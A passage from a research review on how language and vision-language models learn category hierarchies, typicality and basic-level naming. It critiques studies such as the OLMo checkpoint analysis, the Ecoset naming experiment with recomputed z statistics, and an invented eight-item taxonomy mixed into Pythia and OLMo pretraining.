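Shani and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B through training, using 57 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) released by its developers. The match between the model's clusters and human categories improved quickly over roughly the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps (18%), then more slowly. Meanwhile, the layer with the best match moved from layer 28 towards the middle of the network.

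The team interprets this as two phases, in which the model first forms concepts and then reorganises them into a more efficient code. Several other measures also changed quickly and then slowly, including L and the *effective rank*, which estimates how many directions the vectors substantially use. *Learning is Forgetting* found a two-phase pattern in the related model OLMo2 7B, whose representations first expanded and then slowly approached optimal compression.

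Most learning curves rise rapidly and then improve slowly, so this shape alone is weak evidence for two distinct processes. The shift in which layer scores highest is more specific evidence, but scores fluctuate between checkpoints, and if several layers score almost equally well, a small change can make a distant layer the highest-scoring one. Knowing how much better the middle layers scored than layer 28 at the end of training would help in judging this shift. Because nearly all the categories are at one level, the curve also cannot show whether the model learned broad categories before narrow ones.

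### What training on pictures changes

The text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, had one of the highest correlations with human typicality ratings in Shani and colleagues' results. Its static embeddings had a correlation of 0.53 with Rosch's 1973 ratings, which cover only 48 items, compared with 0.44 for word2vec. Training on pictures might help a model learn what a typical bird is, but the higher correlation could also come from training on captions, which differ from ordinary text.

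*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of pictures. The study compared seven language models with vision-language models that other developers had built by training those same models further on pictures and text.

In their main test, which used only text, a model read a description of a scene and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contained any dogs. The team then replaced "dog" with its hypernyms, such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal". For each question, they also made four versions with a word from outside that chain, such as "fruit", and a model got credit only if it answered all five versions correctly. The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs.

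The extra training did not seem to teach the models many new facts about categories. When the team asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The team also used Park and colleagues' method to calculate the similarity between every two WordNet categories in each model. These similarities had correlations of 0.95 or higher between the two models in a pair, and about 0.4 with distances in WordNet for both models.

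This agreement is limited evidence that the models' knowledge stayed much the same. Each vision-language model started from its partner's weights, so its unembedding vectors may have changed little. Both sets of category vectors also came from the same nested word lists, which alone produce some of the similarity. The models' answers to the direct questions are better evidence.

Qin and colleagues conclude that visual training helps models use knowledge they already have. To test this, they examined hidden states in Qwen2.5 and its vision-language counterpart while the models answered the scene questions. In most layers, the vision-language model was more likely to answer correctly when its state for "dog" in the description was closer to its state for "mammal" in the question than to its states for the wrong words. This link was often weaker in the text-only model. The result is only a correlation,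 and the vision-language models were also trained on more text. Training a language model on only the text from the visual training data would show whether the images matter.

The team's evidence for this comes from visual similarity. For each pair of categories, such as "dog" and "mammal", they measured how similar photographs of the narrower category were to photographs of the broader one. Greater similarity predicted higher accuracy in the vision-language model, with a coefficient of 0.52 (standard error 0.19). For the text-only model, the coefficient was 0.23 (standard error 0.17), which is not significantly different from zero. However, the two coefficients are not clearly different from each other. The gap of 0.29 is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 0.25 if we treat the two estimates as independent.

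The effect of visual similarity also varied widely between categories, and tended to be stronger for those whose members look alike, such as "equine", than for broad ones like "animal". If pictures help models by showing which things look alike, they should help more with "dog" than with "animal", since members of a basic-level category have more similar shapes than members of a broader one. Qin and colleagues' questions cannot test this properly, because most of their chains start from everyday nouns like "dog" and move to broader categories, leaving out narrower ones such as "poodle" and "terrier".

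## The level at which models name things

Rosch and colleagues got their most lopsided result by showing students pictures and counting the names they wrote down. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) ran much the same experiment on vision-language models with 28,250 pictures and found basic-level names in more than half the answers. Either a human-like preference for basic-level names or a tendency to use common words would produce this result.

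### Counting names in 28,250 answers

The pictures came from Ecoset, a collection of about 1.5 million images in 565 categories, such as "acorn" and "airplane". Its makers chose these categories because their names are common and concrete. Sawyer and colleagues treat each label as the basic-level name. They gave 50 pictures from each category to two models, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 7B-D, and asked them to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They counted an answer as basic-level if it contained the label.

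Llama's answers contained the label for 17,030 pictures (60%) and Molmo's for 14,766 (52%). The team set the threshold for a human-like preference at 50%, reasoning that people use the basic-level name most. But with three levels to choose from, the most popular one could have a share of only 34%. Both models pass the 50% threshold but fall far short of Rosch's students, who used basic-level names 99% of the time.

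Searching for the label also misclassifies some answers. "A sports car" contains "car", so it counts as basic-level even though it is a subordinate name. "A sofa" does not contain "couch", so it counts as a miss even though both words are at the same level. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that this kind of matching caused weak results in earlier work on open naming, where a model can answer with any words.

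The more serious problem is that wrong answers also count as misses. Sawyer and colleagues describe all the misses as superordinate or subordinate names, but a model that calls an anteater a badger has given the basic-level name of the wrong animal. If Llama misidentified 20% of the pictures, for example, its 17,030 matches would be 75% of its correct answers.

Mistakes at the subordinate level are probably common. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on pictures of living things and found that average accuracy fell from 0.725 for the phylum to 0.382 for the family and 0.123 for the scientific name. Half the pictures show chordates, so a model could score 0.5 on the phylum by always answering "chordate". When the models had to produce a common name without options to choose from, they averaged 0.039. A model that writes "bird" may therefore be giving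 the most specific name it can. Rosch's team checked that students knew most of the subordinate names they were avoiding, and a test of a model's preferences needs the same check.

### Recomputing the statistics

Sawyer and colleagues also compared the 204 biological categories with the 361 others, because they read the human studies as showing that people use subordinate names more often for man-made things. They tested each difference with a z statistic, which measures the gap between two proportions in standard errors:

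z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures, and p is the proportion in both groups together. The printed z values do not follow from the printed counts. For Llama, the label appeared in 6,425 of 10,200 answers about biological things and 10,605 of 18,050 answers about other things, which gives a z of 7 instead of the printed 38. These are the values for all six comparisons:

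| Comparison | Model | Rates from the counts | Printed z | Recomputed z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological against other things | Llama | 63.0%, 58.8% | 38 | 7.0 |
| Biological against other things | Molmo | 54.0%, 51.3% | 30 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary against expert prompt | Llama | 60.3%, 54.4% | 77 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary against expert prompt | Molmo | 52.3%, 49.2% | 17 | 7.3 |
| Biological against other things, expert prompt | Llama | 60.0%, 51.3% | 50 | 14.1 |
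| Biological against other things, expert prompt | Molmo | 48.9%, 49.4% | 9 | −0.7 |

The first five differences are still significant by this test. The last shrinks to almost zero and changes sign, so Molmo used the labels about equally often for the two kinds of thing under the expert prompt.

The test also treats every picture as independent, which matters most for the biological comparison. If a model writes "anchor" for one picture of an anchor, it will probably do so for most of the other 49, so the evidence is closer to 565 observations than to 28,250. If the rates for individual categories had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, Llama's gap of 4.2 points between biological and other things would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant. This problem affects the comparison between prompts less because it uses the same pictures both times.

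Synonyms could explain even a reliable gap. If man-made things have more synonyms ("airplane" can also be "plane" or "aircraft"), the labels will match fewer answers about them.

### Asking the model to be an expert

Birdwatchers use names like "robin" much more often than other people do. To look for a similar shift in models, Sawyer and colleagues prompted each one to name the kind of expert who would study the object in a picture, claim to be that expert, and then describe the object. For a picture of an anchor, one model answered as a "Marinier" and described "a black anchor with a yellow rope". With this prompt, the share of answers containing the label fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo.

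The team took this as the expert shift that Tanaka and Taylor had found in people. But Tanaka and Taylor found both a fall in basic-level names and a rise in correct subordinate names, and the team did not count correct subordinate names. The August 2025 revision of *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* adds that the expert prompts lowered accuracy, so mistakes may account for some of the fall. In the earlier example, if Llama's error rate rose from 20% to 28% and its correct answers kept the same mixture of levels, the share of basic-level names would fall from 60% to 54%.

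The format of the answers could also affect the count in either direction. The team limited every answer to 30 tokens, and the introduction used up some of them, so an answer could end before it reached the name. But an introduction like "I am a dog trainer" contains "dog" whatever comes after it.

An earlier paper, *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies* (Leong and Lake, 2024), tested for the shift more directly by giving personas, such as a bird expert, to two models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA. GPT-4V used more specific names within the persona's subject, while LLaVA did not. Unexpectedly, GPT-4V used basic-level names for dogs more often as a bird expert than with no persona. Leong and Lake conclude that GPT-4V behaves by default like someone with moderate expertise, which a prompt can raise or lower.

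Imitation explains both results without assuming any change in what the model knows. A model trained on a lot of text by birdwatchers could learn that they write "robin" for a robin and just "dog" for a dog. A human expert's shift comes from years of learning to tell robins from sparrows, which a persona doesn't provide.

A model's unembedding vectors for "dog" and "poodle" are the same under every prompt, so if the odds of one name over the other change with the persona, the change must come from the context vector. We therefore cannot predict which name a model will use from the angles between word vectors that the geometric work measures.

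### From kinds of fir to "fir"

A test in text avoids the difficulty of recognising what a picture shows. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Andrea Pedrotti and colleagues compared people and models on 187 Italian basic-level words from 12 superordinate categories, including animals, plants, foods and vehicles. They first asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of each thing, such as kinds of dog. They then gave the same task to eight models, two of which also accept pictures.

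About a third of the models' answers never appeared in a large collection of Italian web text. Many of these followed the pattern of a real name. For example, after "five-armed candelabrum", Llama 3.1 70B gave "thirteen-armed candelabrum". Some other answers were real expressions but not kinds of the thing, such as *piede di porco* ("pig's foot"), which is Italian for a crowbar but was given as a kind of foot.

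The models' genuine answers often differed from people's. The team ranked the answers by how readily people or models produced them and compared the top five for each word. The closest model, Mistral's NeMo 12B, shared 24% of its top five with people on average. The overlap was higher for dogs, where both lists included the German shepherd, the Labrador and the golden retriever. The 24% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two groups of Italians would match each other.

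The next task reversed the direction. The team gave a model up to ten of the kinds people had listed, in a sentence of the form "… are types of fir", and tried every possible category in the last position. The model's choice was the category that gave the sentence the lowest perplexity. These are the proportions of correct choices for five of the models:

| Model | Basic level (187 choices) | Superordinate level (12 choices) |
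|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Idefics2 8B | 0.94 | 0.38 |

All eight models did better at the basic level, even though guessing would be right only 0.5% of the time among its 187 categories, compared with about 8% among the 12 broader ones. Pedrotti and colleagues suggest two ordinary reasons for this apparently strong advantage. Writers probably mention kinds of fir together with the word "fir" more often than with "plant". Many of the names also contain the answer, so a model given "Christmas fir" and "Douglas fir" can predict "fir" with almost no knowledge of trees.

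Another reason is that some of the 12 superordinates overlap. Furniture, furnishings and housing are separate answers, and it isn't obvious which one a household object belongs to. Most of the basic-level words are easier to distinguish. The test also never offers "fir" and "plant" as options in the same choice, so it measures how well a model can recover each level, not which level it is more likely to use.

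Dropping every name that contains the category word would remove the easiest clue. Labrador and dachshund would remain as examples of a dog, in Italian as in English, but Christmas fir would be dropped because it contains "fir". Researchers could also subtract the score that each category word gets with no examples before it, so that a word doesn't score higher just because it is common. This is the same idea as pointwise mutual information.

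In the typicality task, Llama 3.1 70B had to pick the more typical of two kinds, such as an ordinary drinking glass over a shot glass. It did so for 73% of the words for which people had listed at most five kinds, and for 61% of those with more than ten. Guessing would give 50%. The models can therefore identify which kinds come to people's minds first better than chance, even though they rarely produce the same kinds as people.

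A lack of specific vocabulary also does not explain why models use general names, such as "flower" for an orchid. Llama 3.1 70B listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while people listed 5.

### Three explanations for the same name

A model might call a poodle a "dog" because people do so in captions, because "dog" is a common word, or because its representations favour the basic level. For familiar things, all three explanations predict the same name.

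A small calculation shows how much frequency can do by itself. Suppose a set of captions uses "dog" 50 times as often as "poodle" and twice as often as "animal", and each name goes with a random picture from its category. One dog picture in 20 shows a poodle, and so does one animal picture in 100. To find the best guess about the caption for a poodle picture, we multiply each name's frequency by the chance that it goes with a poodle:

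| Name | Relative frequency | Chance of a poodle picture | Product | Probability of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 25 | 1/100 | 0.25 | 7% |
| dog | 50 | 1/20 | 2.5 | 67% |
| poodle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% |

"Dog" has the highest probability, although the calculation doesn't treat the middle level differently from the others. "Animal" is less probable because it covers too many other things, and "poodle" is less probable because it is a rare word. If the three names were equally common, "poodle" would have a probability of 94%. Rogers and McClelland saw something similar in their network, where equal frequencies removed most of the basic-level advantage.

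A preference for common words predicts that a model will call a penguin a "bird", while imitation of human naming and a privileged level in the representations both predict "penguin". Atypical examples like this can therefore test the first explanation against the other two, but they can't show which of the other two is right.

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the choice of language model affects how a vision-language model names colours, independently of how well it processes the image. The models commonly used 21 colour terms, rather than the 11 basic terms from human studies. They also gave identical colours different names depending on the object, so the name a model gives a colour doesn't directly show how it represents that colour.

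People also name things at different levels for different purposes. Gualdoni and Boleda (2024), in *Why do objects have many names?*, analysed a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. English speakers used more specific names for the same colour when the alternatives were similar, saying "magenta" where "purple" would have been ambiguous. The students Rosch tested kept to basic-level names even when these were ambiguous, but they had no partner to help. If the purpose of naming changes the level, a model trained on captions written for different purposes will learn a mixture of levels.

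The evidence for a basic level in representations comes mainly from research on people. *A Linguistic–Sensorimotor Model of the Basic‐Level Advantage in Category Verification* (Wingfield, van Hoef and Connell, 2024) presents a computational model of how people confirm that an object belongs to a category. The model combines knowledge of how words occur in language with knowledge of what things look and feel like and how we act on them. In the simulations, a basic-level advantage arises because "dog" overlaps more with a particular dog than "animal" does, in one or both kinds of knowledge. A language model's vectors could overlap in a similar way, but counting the names it produces will not reveal this.

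### How far frequency predicts the basic level

If basic-level names were simply the most common ones, no experiment with real words could separate the effect of level from the effect of frequency. Hollink and colleagues measured how closely the two are related. They trained a classifier to identify the basic-level concepts among WordNet's fruit, tools and musical instruments, which they had labelled by hand. The classifier used each word's frequency in Google's collection of digitised books, along with features such as word length, number of meanings, and depth in the hierarchy.

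Frequency was the second most useful of the nine features, after depth. When the classifier trained and tested on all three subjects together, its typical agreement with the human labels was 0.66, compared with 0.73 between the two labellers on the same scale. Within fruit alone, agreement reached 0.89. When the classifier trained on two subjects and tested on the third, agreement fell to between 0.27 and 0.40, depending on the subject tested.

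Most of this loss came from features whose typical values differ between subjects. Dividing the structural features, such as depth, by their average for the subject raised agreement for tools from 0.40 to 0.74 and for fruit from 0.30 to 0.62. Frequency did not need this adjustment, which made the results for tools and instruments worse. A common word is therefore a fairly good sign of a basic-level concept in any of the three subjects, so a model that prefers common words would appear to prefer the basic level.

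The relationship is far from perfect, though. Frequency fell to fifth place for fruit, perhaps partly because the counts cover every meaning of a word, so the count for "date" the fruit includes calendar dates. Exceptions in which a basic-level name is rare and a subordinate name is common are useful for testing models, because frequency and category level favor different names. A study of many such pairs could estimate how much each factor contributes. Ecoset is a poor source for them because its makers used frequency to choose the categories.

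### A test with matched names

Invented names give the experimenter more control. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) shows that the method is practical. It used further training to teach vision-language models arbitrary names for shapes. The names were random strings such as "0QK2Z2", people's names such as "Mary", and ordinary words such as "cup". The training tasks were naming a shape, answering yes-or-no questions about it and choosing its name from a list.

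Testing for a basic level would require the shapes to form a hierarchy, like Murphy and Smith's fictitious tools. Suppose there are eight kinds of object in two superordinate categories. Each superordinate category contains two middle categories, and each middle category contains two kinds that share most of their parts. Every object then has three correct names, one at each level.

Matching the frequencies of these names is harder than it sounds, because a broad name applies to more things. If every name appears 800 times in training, a given kind of object will appear with its subordinate name more often than with the others. If each kind appears equally often with all three of its names, the superordinate name becomes the most common word:

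| Training data | Count | Superordinate | Middle | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal word frequency | Uses of each name | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Equal word frequency | Uses for each kind of object | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Equal use for each object | Uses of each name | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| Equal use for each object | Uses for each kind of object | 200 | 200 | 200 |

No single set of training data can match both counts, so the experiment should use both sets. A model that only copied the naming rates in its training data would prefer the subordinate name in the first set and have no preference in the second. A model that also favoured common words would prefer the superordinate name in the second. Frequency doesn't favour the middle name in either set, so it could not explain a model's preference for that name in both.

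Some strings may be easier to produce than others, so the names should all have the same number of tokens, and different copies of the model should learn the same name at different levels. In another set of objects, all members of a superordinate category could share most of their parts. If the model's preferred naming level depends on how features are grouped, it should move up to the superordinate level for these objects.

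Researchers should also measure the similarity between the objects' hidden states before teaching the model any names. *VLMs Need Words* found that learning names made the shapes easier to tell apart in the models' hidden states, so a jump in similarity that appears only after the lessons could be a product of them. It would be much better evidence that the representations influence the model's preferred naming level if the jump existed beforehand at that same level.

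Even then, a model trained on human text might have learned a general tendency to name things by their shape and parts, and applied it to objects nobody had described. Matching the frequency of the new names would not remove that tendency, because the model learned it from familiar names.

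## An invented taxonomy added to pretraining

Invented words also let an experimenter control the categories. In October 2026, Sobotka and colleagues made up eight things and mixed short sentences about them into the ordinary text used to train language models. The sentences never name a category, but things in the same category share properties. When a model learned a new property of one thing, it also became more likely to attribute that property to the thing's closest relative. This is the most direct evidence that shared properties in text can lead a transformer to form categories.

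### Extending a property to similar things

People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones are more willing to believe the same of sparrows than of whales. Psychologists call this kind of inference *category-based property induction*. They test it with properties that participants know nothing about, so the answers depend on how participants relate the animals to one another.

Daniel Osherson and colleagues catalogued patterns in these judgements in 1990. For example, people draw a stronger conclusion about birds in general from a fact about robins than from one about penguins. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested eleven of the patterns and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 reproduced all but one, in which an extra example weakens an argument. People who are told that flies have some property think bees may have it too, but they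 are less confident if they are told that orangutans also have it, perhaps because the property no longer seems specific to insects.

Other studies tested whether models rely on categories or just on similarity. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, taught BERT and two related models facts such as "a robin can dax". The models extended the new ability to other birds more than to other animals. They also favoured an animal's own category in six cases, such as the dolphin, where the animal shared more properties with another category.

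In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four newer models questions such as whether corgis are daxable, given that dogs are. The models' answers followed the taxonomy 79% to 90% of the time. But the models were also more likely to answer yes when the two categories were similar, and the team concluded that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models.

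These studies all used real animals and objects, so the researchers could not control what the models had already read about them. Experiments on people have the same problem, because participants already have a lifetime of experience with birds. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the things as well as their properties.

### Eight things and their properties

The eight things form a balanced tree with two groups of four, each made up of two pairs. Their names, such as "bisder" and "ruper", come from a program that generates pronounceable nonsense words, as do the words for their properties, as in "bisder gruffles deakly".

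The whole set, each group of four, and each pair have two properties of their own. Each thing inherits the properties of every category it belongs to, so it has six. Two things in the same pair share all six, two in the same group of four but different pairs share four, and two in different groups share two.

Bisder also has a property of its own, "chubbles bragely", which is the *probe*. Ruper, the other member of the pair, never appears with this property in training. Each of the remaining six things has one property of its own, which serves as a *control*.

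The team added these facts to the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both families' training text and checkpoints are public, so the team could resume training from a partway checkpoint with the text that came next in each model's original training.

Each batch contained 32 sequences. For 5,000 steps, four of them held invented facts, one for each of the three levels of shared properties and one for the probe and controls. These four were short, so they made up only 2% to 4% of the tokens. The team varied the wording with 30 sentence templates, such as "It is known that…", and shuffled the sentences in every batch. Training then continued for another 5,000 steps without the invented facts.

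Each sequence of shared properties covered all eight things in random order, so the two names in a pair were no closer together on average than any other two names. Related words in Wikipedia, by contrast, do appear closer together. A model could therefore learn that bisder and ruper belong together only from the properties they share. No sentence linked a category to its members, and Nava and Wyart had not tested this case.

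### Measuring how far a property spreads

To measure induction, Sobotka and colleagues compared how likely a model was to give ruper the probe or one of the six controls:

induction advantage = log P(probe | ruper) − average of log P(control | ruper)

They averaged this over 12 sentence templates, 10 of which did not appear in training. The compared properties share a verb and differ only in their adverbs, which all have the same number of tokens.

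For example, suppose a model has read "ruper chubbles" and gives "bragely" a probability of 10%. It gives 2% to each of the two adverbs that belong to the other pair in ruper's group of four, and 1% to each of the four adverbs from the other group. The induction advantage is then

log 0.10 − (2 × log 0.02 + 4 × log 0.01)/6 = −2.30 + 4.37 = 2.07

so the probe is about eight times as likely as a typical control.

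The score would be the same if all six controls had a probability of about 1.3%. It therefore shows whether a model links ruper with bisder, but not whether it links them more closely with the other things in their group of four than with the rest. Separate averages for the two sets of controls would show this, but the team reports only the combined average.

### What the models learned

In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probe became more likely than the controls for ruper, but less likely than it was for bisder. The probe's advantage over the controls for ruper disappeared when the team removed the shared properties from the training text but kept the probe and controls. This comparison shows that the shared properties caused the models to learn the pairing, rather than the names or the measurement method.

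The same pattern appeared when the team repeated the experiment at Pythia's original batch size of 1,024 sequences, where the invented facts made up at most about 0.13% of the tokens. However, the models took longer to separate the probe from the controls.

After the team stopped adding the facts, the models lost both the facts and the grouping within a few hundred steps. Real categories presumably last because ordinary text keeps mentioning what their members have in common.

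The results do not show that a model reasons from bisder to ruper as a person might. The two things have the same shared properties, so a model may just partly confuse them, as the Rumelhart network does with the robin and the salmon early in training. The training text pairs bisder with the probe thousands of times but never pairs ruper with it, so predicting this text perfectly would not require a model to favour the probe for ruper.

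### From pairs to a tree

Sobotka and colleagues clustered the hidden states for the eight names to test whether the models had learned the whole tree. Their method joins the names into four pairs, then joins the pairs into two groups of four, minimizing the average distance within each match. After the models were trained on the facts, the method recovered the entire tree in OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia 160M. It did not do so in either model before this training.

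There are 315 ways to arrange eight names in a tree of this shape, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. However, the method always produces a balanced tree, even if the model has learned only four separate pairs, and the method would then still join the pairs correctly by chance one time in three. The team also shows only one run for each model.

The average similarities are better evidence for the upper level. Across three runs with different vocabularies, hidden states were most similar for things in the same pair, less similar for things that shared only a group of four, and least similar for things in different groups.

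The theory of Saxe and colleagues implies that a network should separate the two groups of four before it separates the pairs within them. Sobotka and colleagues tracked the similarities throughout training but did not report which level separated first. Their results therefore support the theory's account of the final arrangement but do not test the predicted order of separation.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, do report an order, although for an invented grammar. The core of each sentence ends with a word from a category of 40. This category divides into two subcategories of 20 and then four of 10, and the preceding words determine which subcategory is correct. Wang and colleagues trained very small transformers, with one layer and four numbers per word, on these sentences.

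In the run examined most closely, the word vectors had formed the broad clusters by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. At step 15,000, one model's 40 most likely words for the last position were exactly the 40 in the broad category. Words from different subcategories were mixed together within those 40, even though words from the wrong subcategories had never appeared in that context.

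Wang and colleagues then trained 100 models and found that the total probability of the correct broad category rose first, followed by those of the middle and narrow categories. This order is weaker evidence than it looks because the broad category contains every word in the narrower ones, so its total can never be lower than theirs. The vectors, with only four numbers each, may also have delayed the finer distinctions by leaving little room for them.

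### More pretraining and larger models

Sobotka and colleagues also added the facts at different points in pretraining. The induction advantage was generally larger in models that had already trained on more ordinary text, even though none of that text mentioned the invented things. All the runs in each comparison used the same learning rate, so changes in it over pretraining do not explain the difference.

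Making the model larger had the opposite effect. With the same invented facts, the advantage was largest in the smallest Pythia model and was larger in OLMo 2 1B than in the 7B model. The team suggests that larger models can memorise each fact separately, which leaves less pressure to group the things by what they share. Larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster, which supports this explanation.

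A smaller advantage may not be a failure. The text never gives ruper the probe, so a model that distinguishes ruper from bisder more sharply will predict the text better. The models also differed in learning rate as well as size, because each kept the rate from its original training.

In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) also suspect memorisation in larger models. They tested whether a helpful context makes a continuation more likely, for example whether "fast" is more likely after "airplanes with strong engines are" than after "airplanes are". It was more likely in 82% of comparisons for Pythia 14M but only 51% for Pythia 6.9B, with chance at 50%.

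They then trained a model with 68 million parameters from scratch on children's stories, adding sentences about two invented categories. A helpful context raised the probability in 3% of comparisons when those sentences only repeated the bare fact, and in 62% when they described contexts that strengthened or weakened the fact. Sobotka and colleagues' sentences also repeat bare facts, although in 30 wordings, so richer descriptions might change how far their models generalise.

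Larger models may have an advantage when facts are rare. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters in *Why Larger Models Learn More* and found that only the larger ones learned rare, complex tasks. In smaller models, training on common tasks tended to erase progress on rare ones before the next rare example appeared. Sobotka and colleagues put their facts in every batch because their models failed to memorise facts that appeared less often. With rarer facts, a small model might have nothing to generalise from, and the effect of size could reverse.

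### Regrouping the same things

In another experiment, the team trained models on one taxonomy and then on a second that sorted the same names into different categories. The models gradually lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the first taxonomy. The team attributes the weaker learning to interference from the earlier categories. One could test that explanation by keeping the grouping the same in the second phase and changing only the properties. If learning were just as weak, the regrouping would not be the cause.

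A prompt changed the grouping more easily. The team trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B only on the shared properties, then introduced the probe and controls in the prompt. After a few repetitions, both models favoured the probe for the other member of the pair. When the prompt instead described a conflicting taxonomy, the models came to follow it as the number of examples grew.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, likewise found that facts in a prompt can be easier to generalise from than facts learned in training. They replaced the words in a real hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense words, so "gruds are abmes" meant that dogs are mammals. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was generally better at combining these facts when they were in its prompt than after further training on them. But it had difficulty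 in both conditions when the only fact provided about a category was its parent. A tree of eight things with no exceptions may therefore be an unusually easy case.

### Why no middle level stands out

The structure of Sobotka and colleagues' tree does not favour a middle level. All its branches have the same shape, and facts at the same level are equally common. Each category adds two properties, so the number of properties its members share falls by two with each step up the tree.

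Category utility confirms this if we treat the groups of four as superordinate, the pairs as basic and the single things as subordinate. The first row of the table gives the scores for the actual design, leaving out the probe and controls. The second row shows what would happen if each group of four had one property of its own and each pair had three:

| Design | Groups of four | Pairs | Single things |
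|---|---|---|---|
| Two properties per group, two per pair | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| One property per group, three per pair | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

In the actual design, the broadest categories score highest. Moving one property down a level makes the pairs score highest instead, although each thing still has six shared properties.

In the altered design, members of the same pair would share six properties, members of different pairs in the same group of four would share three, and members of different groups would share two. If a model learned this middle level, it should readily extend a new property from one member of a pair to the other, but extend it to the rest of the group only slightly more than to members of other groups. The text contains no category names, so the length or frequency of such names could not explain the result.

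## The order in which categories appear during training

Sobotka and colleagues did not report whether their models separated the two large groups of invented things before the pairs inside them. This question is less clear for ordinary categories, because "the model learned animals before dogs" can mean three things. The model's vectors may separate animals from plants before they separate dogs from birds. The model may learn to use the word "animal" before "dog". Or it may learn to state that a dog is an animal, which requires connecting the two words.

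### Why the three orders can differ

The theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts that a model usually learns broad distinctions first, because every feature that separates animals from plants strengthens the same distinction. A sentence about any animal can help the model learn it, whereas the model learns when to use "poodle" mainly from sentences that contain the word.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to learn either a distinction or a word. In every million words of text, "dog" occurs 100 times, "animal" 50 times and "poodle" twice, while the names of all animals together occur 1,000 times:

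| What the model learns | Examples per million words | Words of text needed |
|---|---|---|
| That animals differ from plants | 1,000 | 10 million |
| When to use "dog" | 100 | 100 million |
| When to use "animal" | 50 | 200 million |
| When to use "poodle" | 2 | 5 billion |

The model makes a broad distinction first, but the first of the three names it learns is the basic-level one, "dog". In this example, that happens only because "dog" is the most common of the three words. Basic-level names might also have a small advantage of their own, as they did in Rogers and McClelland's network, where things with the same basic-level name are similar to one another.

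Writers seldom state that a dog is an animal, since their readers already know it, but parents do tell children such things. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) points out that such statements also suggest which categories belong at the same level, such as chairs, tables and sofas under "furniture". A language model could learn that a dog is an animal from sentences that say so, or infer it from how people use the two words. It might also complete "a dog is an" correctly because it has memorised the phrase.

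### Small models trained on simple sentences

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extend Saxe and colleagues' theory to models that predict the next word. One of their examples uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". They make a table with a row for each possible next word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average and split the table into modes.

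The mode with the largest singular value separates plants such as "tulip" from animals such as "shark". The next mode separates "dog" and "cat" from "trout" and "eagle". Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that, under simplifying assumptions, a model learns modes with larger singular values faster, so in this example it learns broader categories first.

The toy world gives the same result. If we turn each feature into a context, such as "The organism that has four legs is", the splits keep their singular values, and the superordinate split is still the strongest. Subtracting the averages removes only the mode in which all words have the same value.

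The theory assumes that training can adjust the vector for each context freely. A real model computes that vector from the words in the context, so what it learns about one context affects others. The table also ignores frequency, so a word that follows a context once counts as much as one that follows it a thousand times. The theory therefore applies better to the order in which distinctions appear than to the order in which names appear.

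A real transformer may also have to learn which words tend to follow a relation, such as "can", before it can distinguish categories at all. Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, turned Rumelhart's facts into 92 sentences, such as "robin can fly", and trained a one-layer transformer to predict the last word. At first, the model predicted words like "grow" and "fly" after "can" whatever the item was, and favoured the ones that follow "can" most often. It learned only later to take account of whether the sentence was about a robin or an oak.

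Information about the relation, which comes immediately before the missing word, passes through two weight matrices on the way to the output, while information about the item passes through four. Jones and McClelland report that the structure of the training data predicts how learning proceeds, as in Saxe and colleagues' theory. Given their result, a larger model's early success at predicting "animal" may only mean that the model has learned which words are common in that position.

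Models that Wang and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar learned broad categories before narrow ones. Word order does not explain this, because the models still learned in that order when the team rearranged the earlier categories in the sentence in six ways and trained ten models on each version.

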